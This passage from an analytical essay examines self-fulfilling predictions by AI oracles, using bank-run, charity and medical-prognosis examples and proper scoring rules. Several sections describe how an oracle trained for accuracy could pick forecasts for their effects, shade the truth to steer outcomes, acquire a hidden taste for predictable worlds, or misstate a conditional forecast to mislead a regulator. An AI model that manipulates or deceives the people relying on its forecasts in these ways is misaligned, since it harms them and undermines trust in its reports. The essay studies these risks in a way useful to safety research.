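- It creates a risk of catastrophe by any means.

Maxwell answered that he meant unexpected and unwanted behaviour that could be catastrophic, and that most of these would qualify.

Demski thus lists giving self-fulfilling answers separately from choosing them strategically. The oracle whose training drifted to 2% only does the first, while the oracle that compared scores does both. Comparing scores doesn't require a long-term plan, because a myopic oracle gets a better score on the question it is answering.

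Demski's example of a prophecy that society has already settled on is that money is valuable, which is true because everybody expects it to stay true. If an oracle predicted that money would still be worth something next year, the prediction would be self-fulfilling, but hardly anyone would mind. Similarly, the healthy bank's depositors already trust it, so announcing 97% leaves things as they are, while announcing 2% overturns an arrangement that was working. This difference explains much of the alarm about the 2% forecast, and the difference would remain even if the oracle had picked both figures in the same way.

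Demski pointed out that drift is harder to separate from choice in practice than in his list. Suppose a man often asks a predictor what he is going to do, and tends to do whatever it predicts if he can see how. At first it predicts him in the ordinary way. His behaviour then becomes a little more regular, and the predictor learns the new regularities, especially those produced by the predictions that worked best as suggestions. Although nobody programmed the predictor to look for fixed points, the man and the predictor together carry out an optimisation, according to Demski. If the predictor begins to anticipate where this process is heading, he says, it will skip to that result and do more of the optimisation itself.

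Drift can also happen without training. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to Maxwell's post, describes operators who keep asking a predictor the same question. Each time, the predictor has access to its previous answer and forecasts how people will respond to it, so its answers can move step by step towards a fixed point, like the newspaper's corrected forecasts of a bank run.

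An observer who sees only the answers may be unable to tell which process produced them. Vanessa Kosoy gave a small model in a comment on Maxwell's post. In each round, a predictor names one of two outcomes, A or B. If it names A, A follows 99% of the time and B 1%. If it names B, B always follows. The predictor doesn't account for its influence on the outcome. It treats the outcomes as tosses of a biased coin, estimates the bias, and names A and B at the estimated rates. If it names B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it learns to name B slightly more often, and it eventually names B in practically every round. An oracle that deliberately sought perfect accuracy would also have picked B, but this predictor reached B without comparing the two options.

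One way to distinguish drift from choice is to change what would happen if the oracle gave the other accurate answer. Suppose that trusted banks became safer, so that the higher accurate answer rose from 97% to 99.9%, while panicking banks failed as often as before. An oracle that compares scores would switch to the higher answer, because its expected penalty would fall from 0.020 to 0.001. An oracle that had drifted to 2% would stay there, since 2% would still match everything it observed. The case of the man who follows suggestions falls in between, because a suggestion he found easier to follow could replace the current one, but only if the predictor happened to try it. So "No" under "Chosen for its effects" is right for the drifting oracle only if nothing in its training favours forecasts that people follow.

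### Can truth settle the answer?

Some people argue that this problem cannot arise for a genuine oracle, because an oracle is not an agent. Powerful agents are worrying because they select outputs to bring about certain results, and will select different outputs if people try to stop them. On this view, an oracle's answers depend on a criterion such as truth, which does not depend on how people will respond. A different response from readers would change the consequences of an answer but not the answer itself.

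This argument works well for many questions. The boiling point of a compound does not depend on whether the person asking wants to make a medicine or a poison, and an oracle that reports it is not steering anyone towards either. The argument also answers those who claim that any system becomes an agent as soon as people act on its output. But in at least one exchange, the person making the argument explicitly excluded self-fulfilling prophecies, and it cannot simply be extended to them.

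The criterion for a performative prediction is its accuracy after the announcement, which depends on how people respond. This is true even of the failing bank. If its depositors ignored all forecasts and stayed calm, its chance of survival would be about 10% instead of 2.2%, so an accurate oracle would announce a different number. This only slightly weakens the argument, because the oracle's answer changes when the facts change, just as it would if the bank had made better loans, and there is still only one accurate answer.

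But two answers satisfy the criterion for the healthy bank, so something else has to determine which one the oracle gives. If that is the expected score, the oracle's answer depends on what each announcement would make people do, which contradicts the argument.

The oracle's answer may even change when someone intervenes. Suppose a regulator offers emergency loans to banks in a run, so that their failure is no longer almost certain and the lower accurate answer rises from 2% to 20%. The expected penalty for that answer is now 0.16, so the oracle switches to 97%. The regulator would welcome this, but the oracle switched only because the outcome is more predictable. If the regulator had instead made the survival of trusted banks less predictable, the scoring would have favored the answer that causes a run even more strongly.

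Also in reply to Maxwell, a commenter called Bunthut described a stranger way that a predictor might select among self-fulfilling predictions. In the example, a predictor has a rough model of itself, in which the metal box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Its owner asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a hundred years. That depends on how hard he works to protect them, which depends on what the box tells him. The less secure he thinks they are, the more paper copies he will make, and the more paperclips he will need. The predictor therefore concludes that the box will announce the lowest self-fulfilling probability. Since it is the box, it announces that figure, which then proves correct. Nobody wanted paperclips and the predictor was only trying to be accurate, but its belief about itself determined which of the accurate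 answers it gave, and giving that answer confirmed the belief.

A commenter on Bengio's proposal raised a related worry about systems that only explain data. Several models of the world might fit everything people have observed, and each might give consistent answers to every question. A very capable system could choose between them, and nobody could check whether it was doing so. But these models can't all be true, so better evidence might eventually rule out the wrong ones, whereas no evidence about the healthy bank would show that 2% was wrong once the oracle had announced it.

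A tie-breaking rule that doesn't depend on the effects of the oracle's answers can partly repair the argument. Demski notes that a system that explicitly looks for fixed points has to select one somehow, even if at random. If the oracle tossed a coin between 97% and 2%, its answer would still determine whether the bank survived, but the answer would not have been chosen for that effect. One could instead ask the oracle to choose whichever accurate answer is better for people. Hudson and Treutlein point out that developers would then have to give it good values, a problem they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

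### Accurate, reasonable and still chosen

The hardest case remains the oracle that picks 2% because it will score better. A depositor reads the forecast and correctly reasons that if the bank has a 2% chance of surviving, she should take her money out today. The forecast contains no false statement and doesn't appeal to her emotions or pressure her. She would do the same even if she understood bank runs perfectly. If manipulation has to bypass or corrupt people's reasoning, the oracle has not manipulated her.

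Her position resembles that of Rudinow's psychiatrist, who responds correctly to a situation that somebody else has arranged for her. Riker would count this as manipulation, but Mills would not. However, the man in Rudinow's example tricks a police officer, while nobody is tricked in the bank's case. Each depositor's situation is bad because the other depositors are leaving, and they are leaving for the same good reason as she is.

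But the depositors may well be mistaken about where the number came from. Someone who asks how likely a bank is to survive will naturally assume that the evidence about the bank settled the figure, as it does for the failing bank. In fact the evidence allowed two figures, and the oracle chose the one with the better expected score. The oracle has not stated anything false, but it has let her believe that the evidence alone determined its answer. On Noggle's account, a false belief of this kind could be enough for manipulation if the oracle was trying to produce it. An oracle that optimizes only for its score need not be trying to make her believe anything about how it works.

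It also matters whether the mistake affects what she does. Suppose she alone learns that 97% would have been just as accurate. She should still run, because everybody else is about to. Gaslighting loses much of its power over a victim who recognises it, but a single depositor gains nothing from understanding the oracle. Now suppose all the depositors learn it before they act, and each knows that the others have too. The original f would no longer describe how they behave, since it described their reaction to a single number. They would have the chance to decide together, and could agree to leave their money where it is or ask the bank's managers to reassure everyone. Many of them would have a strong reason to do so, though some might still run because they didn't trust the others.

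The information the oracle withholds is therefore valuable to the depositors as a group but almost worthless to any one of them. This makes the case for calling the forecast manipulative much stronger for the group than for any individual. The oracle has used the depositors' trust to make a choice they could have made for themselves, and they do not know there was a choice. This influence is hidden, as Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires, but their definition also requires it to be intentional. By contrast, if the oracle announced that both figures were accurate and that it was publishing 2% for the sake of its score, it would be hard to call this manipulation, even if the depositors still panicked.

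Human forecasters can be in the same position. Maxwell imagines a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares are overpriced and will still be overpriced in a month. Publishing this view would make investors sell until the shares were no longer overpriced, and the column would then be wrong. The analyst therefore conscientiously looks for a column that will still be true after investors have read it. But suppose that two columns pass this test, one cheerful and one gloomy, and the analyst publishes the gloomy one after betting against the shares. Most people would call that manipulation, even though every sentence in the column is true. If the analyst chose it to improve a forecasting record instead, the motive would be less greedy, but the investors would be treated the same way and would have much the same complaint if they found out.

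The comparison favours calling the oracle's forecast manipulative, at least when the oracle itself compares the effects of its answers and the depositors do not know that it does. It also implies, awkwardly, that a forecast that keeps the bank open can be manipulative. If the lower accurate answer were 10% instead of 2%, its expected penalty would be 0.09, and the same oracle would announce 97% because that scored better. The depositors would leave their money in a sound bank, and few of them would feel manipulated. But the oracle would have picked its answer in the same way and told them just as little about it. Anyone who says that it manipulated the depositors into running should also say that it manipulated them into staying, just as philosophers already call some well-meant nudges manipulative.

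## Can a self-fulfilling prediction do harm without manipulating anyone?

A self-fulfilling prediction can do harm without manipulating anyone, just as a forecast that keeps a sound bank open may manipulate people without harming them. In one thought experiment, a slightly perverse donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give. If it predicts £P, he tears up the cheque and writes another for £(P−1), or gives nothing if P is zero. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it gets £999,999. Only a prediction of £0 comes true, so a charity that insists on being accurate gets nothing.

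The accurate prediction would still be zero whatever amount he first meant to give, and however much he took off each time, even if it were only a penny. If he instead added £1 each time, up to a limit of £2,000,000, that limit would be the only accurate prediction. Predicting £1,000,000 would have been wrong by only £1, and the charity gives up £999,999 to remove that error. If the charity tolerated errors of £1, every figure from £0 to £2,000,000 would be acceptable, so accuracy would no longer determine which one to predict.

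Nobody manipulates anyone in this story. An oracle predicting on the charity's behalf would have only one accurate answer, like the oracle that assessed the failing bank, so it would not be choosing an answer for its effects. But the charity would have had its million pounds if the donor had never asked for a prediction, whereas the bank would probably have failed anyway.

Few real donors are like this. Large gifts usually follow long deliberation by several people, and a forecast has little effect on them. When predictions do change outcomes, notably in politics, the possible outcomes were often about equally likely already. So what happens after a prediction will usually be close to what would have happened without it.

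The main exception is a prediction that makes people rethink what they are doing. Suppose the owner of a company worth $1 million that earns $100,000 a year asks a capable AI to forecast next year's profit, and it answers zero. She assumes it has foreseen a serious problem and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If it had answered $10 million, she might have looked for a project that could conceivably earn that much, cancelled the others and put everything into that gamble, and the extra money might have made it succeed. Stranger self-fulfilling figures may also exist, if a system can find them.

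### Errors that leave no trace

The owner took the forecast of zero as evidence of a problem that existed whether or not she read the forecast. King and Mertens call this a "process mistake", in which people treat something as independent of their actions when their actions affect it. People often discover such mistakes because the prediction fails, but they can't discover one this way when the prediction is self-fulfilling.

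In one example, three police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software bug makes the predictions practically random. The first captain sends extra patrols to the predicted areas. More officers record more crime, so after a month the predictions look good. The second uses the predictions only to share the hardest beats among her officers, without changing how heavily they patrol each area. Her crime figures don't match the predictions, so she starts looking for the fault. The third sends officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress. They record less crime there, so she also learns that something is wrong. Only the first captain has no reason to doubt the predictions, because her patrols made them come true.

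Checking predictions against outcomes is the usual, and sometimes the only, way to assess a forecaster, but here it reinforces the error. The first captain trusts the next predictions more, and if the data scientists add her crime figures to their data, the model learns a pattern that her patrols created. Similarly, an official looking back at the 2% forecast would see that the bank had failed and the oracle had been right, and might conclude that the bank had been unsound. Depositors elsewhere would take the next forecast more seriously. The more strongly they react to forecasts, the more likely it is that for other healthy banks, too, a forecast of failure would prove as accurate as a forecast of survival.

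King and Mertens add that it is hard to hold anyone accountable. The forecaster can say that she only made a prediction, and the people who acted on it can say that they only prepared for what was coming. Both may be sincere. This criticism applies less to an oracle that models its readers well, which does not make the process mistake itself. But its readers can still make that mistake, and they will not notice because the forecast is accurate.

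### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors face this problem when a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented patient, Hans. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors expect that if he ever wakes, his quality of life will be extremely poor. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. He would have had a poor outcome anyway if the tests were right, but he might have recovered if they were wrong, and the doctors see the same result in both cases. Everyone understands that withdrawing support will lead to his death, and nobody hides anything from the family, so the case meets none of the criteria for manipulation except, possibly, harm.

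The error can also spread to new tests, because researchers may judge a new test against deaths that an older test caused. Doctors cannot simply keep treating everyone to find out which prognoses were wrong, because when a prognosis was right, treatment would bring about the outcome that the family wanted to avoid.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation and admitted to a Pittsburgh centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. Another 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have treated them less aggressively. Thirty-eight specialists reviewed these 1,431 deaths, three or four to a case, and independently estimated each patient's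 chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. At least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (63.8%), and all of them did in 227 (15.9%).

A 1% chance in the opinion of one specialist is a low threshold. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases (14.2%). The specialists also knew that the patients had died, and had formed their judgement without seeing what happens to such patients when treatment continues. They did well on 30 patients who had recovered and whose outcomes the researchers concealed, always putting the chance above 25%, but nobody can run that check on the patients who died. We can learn little from the records alone about how many of them would have recovered. Counting all 1,431 as possible recoveries would raise the share of patients with a good outcome from 26% to 86%.

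Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors go on treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days, excluding anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them (32.7%) had a good outcome. Early tests were sometimes misleading. Of the 29 patients who later did well and had first-week results for pupil and corneal reflexes, five had shown neither reflex. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable results from different kinds of test, and none of them did well. Earlier studies from South Korea and Italy in which withdrawal had little or no influence on the results also found no false predictions of a poor outcome when two tests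 agreed.

Sixteen patients are too few to rule out an occasional error, and these criteria identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who had poor outcomes. Still, the results suggest that the gravest prognoses are mostly right, and that the greater danger is acting early or on a single test. Doctors often withdraw support three to ten days after the arrest, before the second week's results are complete.

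### Accurate models that harm patients

Statistical models can do the same kind of harm, and the harm can make them look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, because their outlook is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it was helping.

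In an invented example with 100 patients of each kind, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. The new policy reduces the number of survivors from 100 to 80. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients it ranked lower now die more often. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose scores on this measure rose by more than 0.1.

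They call a model self-fulfilling if this measure stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it, a looser condition than f(p) = p. In the invented example, the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours when only 20% of those patients survive, so comparing its predictions with actual survival would reveal the problem. They also prove that, in their setting, a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after the hospital starts using it is useless for deciding on treatment. Either the hospital treats the same patients as before, or it changes treatment only where treatment has no effect.

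If the oracle anticipated the hospital's response, its forecasts would not reveal the problem in this way. Suppose the hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. The only accurate forecast for a fast-growing tumour is then 20%, because the patient goes without treatment and has a 20% chance of surviving. Treatment would have doubled that chance. The fault is in the hospital's rule, which selects patients who are likely to live instead of patients whom radiotherapy would help.

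Retraining a model on its own results can make matters worse. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that withholds a machine for oxygenating the blood from anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds the machine from such patients, they die, and after retraining on these deaths the model predicts a 0% chance. The machine might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital would have no way of knowing.

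### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also do good by preventing what it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerous falls in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone and the fall does not happen, the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. A hospital that judged it by accuracy might stop using it. Requiring forecasts to be correct after people have acted on them would therefore allow the 20% forecast that causes cancer patients to go without treatment, but rule out the forecast that protects patients with sepsis.

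A warning can prove false because people act on it. The biblical prophet Jonah foretold the destruction of Nineveh, but its people repented and were spared. Similarly, a teacher might warn a student that he will fail, and he then studies hard enough to pass. The student benefits, but others may take the teacher's next warning less seriously and fail when they could have prepared.

A trusted forecaster could have a similar effect on a market. Many people copy the investor Warren Buffett, and their purchases raise the price of whatever he has bought. Suppose he avoids private equity, which is investment in companies not listed on a stock exchange, because he thinks it is overvalued. His judgement is self-fulfilling at first, because other investors leave and private equity firms lose value. But those firms now have less money to invest, so they drop their weaker prospects. Their returns then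 rise, and his warning looks mistaken. This assumes that the firms can tell good prospects from bad, and the effect would be hard to confirm from market data because so much else affects returns. Investors who had seen this happen several times would also learn to allow for the later rise.

An oracle in this position can report what its forecast depends on. The teacher can tell the student that he will probably fail as things stand, but will pass if he studies three hours a day. The market oracle can forecast that private equity will do badly if investors keep putting in as much money as now, and better if many of them leave. For the healthy bank, the oracle could report a 97% chance of survival if depositors leave their money in and 2% if they rush to withdraw it.

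Conditional forecasts probably move people less than a blunt prediction of disaster does, which matters if the aim is to get them to take precautions. They are also harder to check, since only one of the conditions comes about and a poor forecaster can always claim to have been right about the other.

### What the word "manipulation" adds

The charity's loss and the cancer patients' deaths are just as bad whether or not they count as the result of manipulation. Most remedies don't depend on that classification either. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign hospitals or wards to work with or without a model and then compare how their patients fare. They also recommend models that predict how a patient would do under each treatment. For a fast-growing tumour in the invented example, such a model would report 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without, so the hospital would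 see whom to treat. Deposit insurance also calms depositors whether they are reacting to a false rumour or an accurate forecast.

The word "manipulation" matters more for blame. Mertens and colleagues hold that a death like Hans's can be tragic without anyone having acted wrongly. They think the doctors would be at fault if they refused to acknowledge that their prognosis and decision had settled an uncertain outcome. So people can deserve blame for how they handle a self-fulfilling forecast even if they manipulated nobody. Accusing someone of manipulation means also claiming that they took advantage of people who trusted the forecast. King and Mertens argue that people can intentionally bring about a self-fulfilling prophecy only while others involved are confused about it or unaware of it, because a group that fully understood it would be carrying out a plan, not making a prediction. They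 note that anyone who does this and then denies having influenced the outcome can be accused of "agency laundering". A company could face the same accusation if it knew that its oracle picked forecasts for their effects but told customers that the oracle only reported the facts.

Whether a system counts as manipulative can decide whether a law applies to it. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques would not cover a hospital model that gave honest estimates, no matter how many patients were harmed. Other rules govern medical software, but van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring it in use focus on predictive performance, which in their cancer example improves as more patients die.

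Whether or not the answers count as manipulation, the remedy depends on how the oracle arrives at them. If the oracle has only one accurate answer, the hospital can fix the problem by treating patients with fast-growing tumours again, because the oracle will then report their better chances. With an oracle that picks among accurate answers by expected score, a remedy works only if it also changes which answer scores best, as the regulator's emergency loans did for the healthy bank.

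## Does grading an oracle on accuracy reward it for changing the world?

Grading an oracle on accuracy rewards it for changing the world whenever its forecasts can make events easier to predict. An accurate forecast of a near-certain event scores better on average than an accurate forecast of a toss-up. This does no harm when forecasters have no influence over events, because they can't turn a toss-up into a near-certainty.

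### Why honesty pays when nobody reacts

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for rain and the real probability is q. If it rains, the penalty is (1 − p)², and if it stays dry, the penalty is p². The expected penalty, or expected loss, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² is the squared error of the forecast, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the rain is. It is 0.25 when the chance of rain is 50% and falls to zero when rain is either certain or impossible. If the real chance is 30%, an honest forecaster expects to lose 0.21, while one who announces 10% or 50% expects to lose 0.25. Neither can reduce the 0.21, so the best policy is to report the real chance, which makes the squared error zero.

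A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other forecast gives a worse one. The Brier score and the logarithmic rule are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Developers use the same formula to train large language models to predict text.

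This guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. It is reasonable for a forecast of rain but not for a forecast that a bank will fail, because depositors who read the forecast may withdraw their money.

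### The score of an accurate answer

For the bank, the real probability q is f(p), so the expected loss becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The oracle's announcement now affects both parts of the expected loss. At a fixed point the error is zero, so the expected loss is p(1 − p). The healthy bank's 2% answer therefore beats its 97% answer, with a loss of 0.0196 against 0.0291. The logarithmic rule ranks the two answers the same way, with expected losses of 0.098 and 0.135. Both rules favour the bank's failure here only because 2% is closer to certainty than 97%. If the accurate answers had been 98% and 3%, both would have favoured survival.

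No strictly proper scoring rule gives all accurate answers the same expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an accurate answer lying between two others never scores best. In their newspaper example, a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would be accurate once published. Under the Brier score, the 60% forecast has an expected loss of 0.24 and the other two have 0.09 each, so the newspaper's AI has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely to the one that makes it likely.

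Developers could choose a lopsided scoring rule that is still strictly proper but gives higher scores to accurate forecasts of survival. The oracle would then score higher by announcing 97%, even though the outcome would be slightly less predictable. But the developers would have to decide which outcome to favour on every question, and they would be giving the oracle an incentive to prefer that outcome.

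### When the best-scoring answer is false

So far the oracle has been choosing between accurate answers. If a bank's depositors react more moderately, f(p) might be 0.36 + 0.4p, so each extra percentage point in the announced chance of survival raises the real chance by 0.4 points. The only fixed point is then 60%, but another forecast scores better.

| Announced chance of survival | Real chance afterwards | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
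|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

The oracle scores best by announcing an 80% chance of survival, but the bank then survives with probability 68%, so the answer is neither honest nor self-fulfilling. Even announcing that the bank is certain to survive scores as well as telling the truth.

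The penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny because the score squares the error. Raising the announcement from 60% to 61% adds 0.000036 to the expected loss through error, but subtracts 0.000816 by making the bank's survival less uncertain. Further exaggeration keeps lowering the expected loss until the announcement reaches 80%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of improving a score "learning" and "steering". If the bank's chances had stayed at 60%, announcing 80% would have raised the expected loss from 0.240 to 0.280. Because the announcement steers the chances up to 68%, the expected loss instead falls to 0.232.

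A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once its own influence on the outcome is counted. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 and illustrated it with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With suitable numbers, their example gives exactly the result above.

The best defence of the oracle that announced 2% against the charge of manipulation was that its figure was true. An oracle that announces 80% while expecting 68% can't be defended that way, because it is telling depositors something it does not believe in order to affect what they do. People who consider self-fulfilling predictions milder than deception are usually thinking of accurate ones, but a proper scoring rule does not ensure that an oracle's predictions are accurate.

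The newspaper's AI would have a similar reason to mislead its readers. Under the Brier score, it does best by forecasting that a run is certain. That forecast makes the probability of a run 94.6%, higher than at any of the three fixed points, and the expected loss is 0.054 instead of 0.09.

### Would a different scoring rule help?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward a dishonest report, even when there is exactly one honest answer. Their proof starts with a case where readers respond to any forecast p by making the event happen with probability p, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then honest, but some score better than others. Under the Brier score, 80% beats 60%. Suppose f then shifts very slightly towards 60%, so that 60% is the only fixed point. A forecast of 80% is now slightly wrong, but if the shift is small enough, the penalty for the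 error is smaller than the advantage 80% had over 60%.

They also show that this is the normal case. Under the Brier score, raising the announcement slightly from a fixed point p changes the expected loss at the rate

f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f, or how far the outcome moves for each point of movement in the forecast. This is zero only if readers do not react to small changes at p, or if p is exactly 50%. Otherwise the oracle can improve its score by shading the truth in one direction. If f is a smooth curve drawn at random in any of a broad range of ways, the chance that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%. The 2% forecast for the healthy bank could still be the best one if, say, every depositor has already run by the time the forecast falls to 5%, because f is then flat around 2%.

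If developers know a limit on how steep f can be, they can make the dishonesty as small as they like for a question with two possible outcomes. They can use an exponential rule, whose penalty for a given small mistake grows very quickly as the probability rises. In the example with a slope of 0.4, an exponential rule that holds the error to one percentage point would penalize a small mistake near 67% about 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this accuracy has much the same drawback.

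Even this remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as the bank surviving, failing or being bought by a rival. Whatever proper rule the developers choose, readers can react in ways that make every best-scoring forecast wrong by more than a certain amount. When the forecast's influence is weak, this unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

### How large the errors might be

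Under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the real probability is at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the example with a slope of 0.4, the report is 30 points from 50%, so the gap can be at most 12 points, and it is exactly 12. The logarithmic rule leaves a smaller gap in this example, about 8 points, because its best-scoring report is about 73% and the bank then survives with probability 65%. It also never rewards reporting certainty about an uncertain event, since the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

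An oracle can lower its expected loss by announcing a probability that is close to the one it brings about but far from the only accurate answer. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecaster whose predictions shift the probability of the outcome almost point for point. Applied to a bank, their example gives a survival probability of 0.024 + 0.97p when the oracle announces p, up to p = 80%, and 80% for any higher announcement. Only an announcement of 80% is accurate, and its expected loss is 0.160. If the oracle instead announces that the bank has no chance, the survival probability falls to 2.4% and the expected loss is 0.024. The announcement is off by only 2.4 points, but a bank that would probably have survived almost certainly fails. Restricting oracles to questions with a single, desirable self-fulfilling answer would therefore not prevent this problem.

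Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear functions f. They measured each error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the announced and real probabilities. The average error was 0.10, the median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors exceeded 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when readers reacted more strongly, but depended somewhat more on how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. The results suggest that dishonest incentives are common, but they give little idea of how large the errors would be in practice, because the functions are not models of real readers.

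### Forecasts for each possible decision

Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring can also reward lying in conditional forecasts, such as the teacher's separate predictions for a student who studies and one who doesn't. In an example adapted from theirs, a regulator must choose between two plans for a troubled bank. The bank would have a 50% chance of surviving with a merger and a 25% chance with a loan. The regulator picks whichever plan the oracle rates higher.

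If the oracle is honest, the regulator chooses the merger and the oracle's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it claims that the merger has a 20% chance of working and reports 25% for the loan, the regulator chooses the loan and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody will discover the lie from the results, because nobody tries the merger. The forecast for the loan is perfectly accurate, but the bank's chance of survival has halved. This is much closer to ordinary deception than anything in the original bank example.

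One response is to penalise only the error and leave out the uncertainty. Developers cannot observe the real probability, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the squared error without bias if developers observe at least two outcomes after the same forecast. That might work for a large group of similar banks, but a single bank provides only one outcome for the year. Penalising only the error also leaves 97% and 2% tied for the healthy bank, because neither forecast has any error, so something other than the score would have to decide between them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead uses several competing predictors.

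### Correcting a forecast instead of choosing its effects

Performative stability is another standard for a good forecast, alongside performative optimality. A forecast is performatively stable if, holding fixed the real probability that follows its announcement, no other announcement would have scored better. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the only stable forecasts are fixed points, which are announcements that match the probability that follows them.

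In the example with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, when an oracle announces an 80% chance of survival, 68% of such banks survive, so a forecast of 68% would have matched that outcome better. If the oracle then announces 68%, only 63.2% survive. The next correction leads to 61.3%, and further corrections approach 60%. Each correction improves the match with the outcomes already observed. The oracle never compares the world that follows a forecast of 80% with the world that follows a forecast of 60%, so nothing keeps its forecast at 80%.

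Oesterheld and colleagues consider stability a safer aim because the forecasts are honest and the fixed point reached depends on where the process begins, not on which one scores best. But for the healthy bank, forecasts of 2% and 97% are equally stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable forecast produces are always consistent with it, even if a very different forecast would have scored better.

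Equally accurate forecasts can get very different scores. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm that may randomise can always find forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests after publication, even when f has jumps. But it also shows that such forecasts can have the worst score available. For instance, if readers always make the event exactly as likely as forecast, announcing 50% is accurate but has an expected loss of 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% is just as accurate and has no loss.

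### Predictable outcomes, not fixed points

An oracle that maximises its score is under pressure to make outcomes predictable, and will give up some accuracy to do so, at least under a rule like Brier's that treats both outcomes alike. With the moderate depositors, the self-fulfilling answer was 60%, and the oracle could improve its score by moving away from it. "Self-fulfilling prophecy" is therefore a poor name for what the score rewards. The phrase suits a process that keeps correcting its forecasts until they match the results.

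This pressure exists even when no prediction can fulfil itself. The regulator in the earlier example rescues any bank whose announced chance of survival is below 60%, which raises its real chance to 95%. Banks it doesn't rescue have a 40% chance, so no announcement is accurate. If the oracle must report a whole percentage, its best answer is 59%, with an expected loss of 0.177, compared with 0.280 for 60%. It understates the bank's chances by 36 points to bring about the rescue. The depositors benefit only because rescued banks happen to be easier to predict.

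Heitzig describes a "taste for worlds that are easier to predict" as one hidden goal that a predictor might acquire. This goal would matter more for an oracle that answers many questions about the same institutions than for one that gives a single forecast, because its answer to one question could make later questions easier to predict too. A myopic system would have no reason to make later questions easier, though it could still announce 80% for the moderate bank.

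A real oracle may not find the best-scoring answer, because it may not know f. If it had to learn by trial and error that forecasting 80% scores better than forecasting 60%, it would have to detect a difference of 0.008 in average loss, and losses on individual banks vary by chance far more than that. It would need roughly 5,500 forecasts of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error. A system that could model depositors well enough to calculate f could find the best-scoring answer without any trials.

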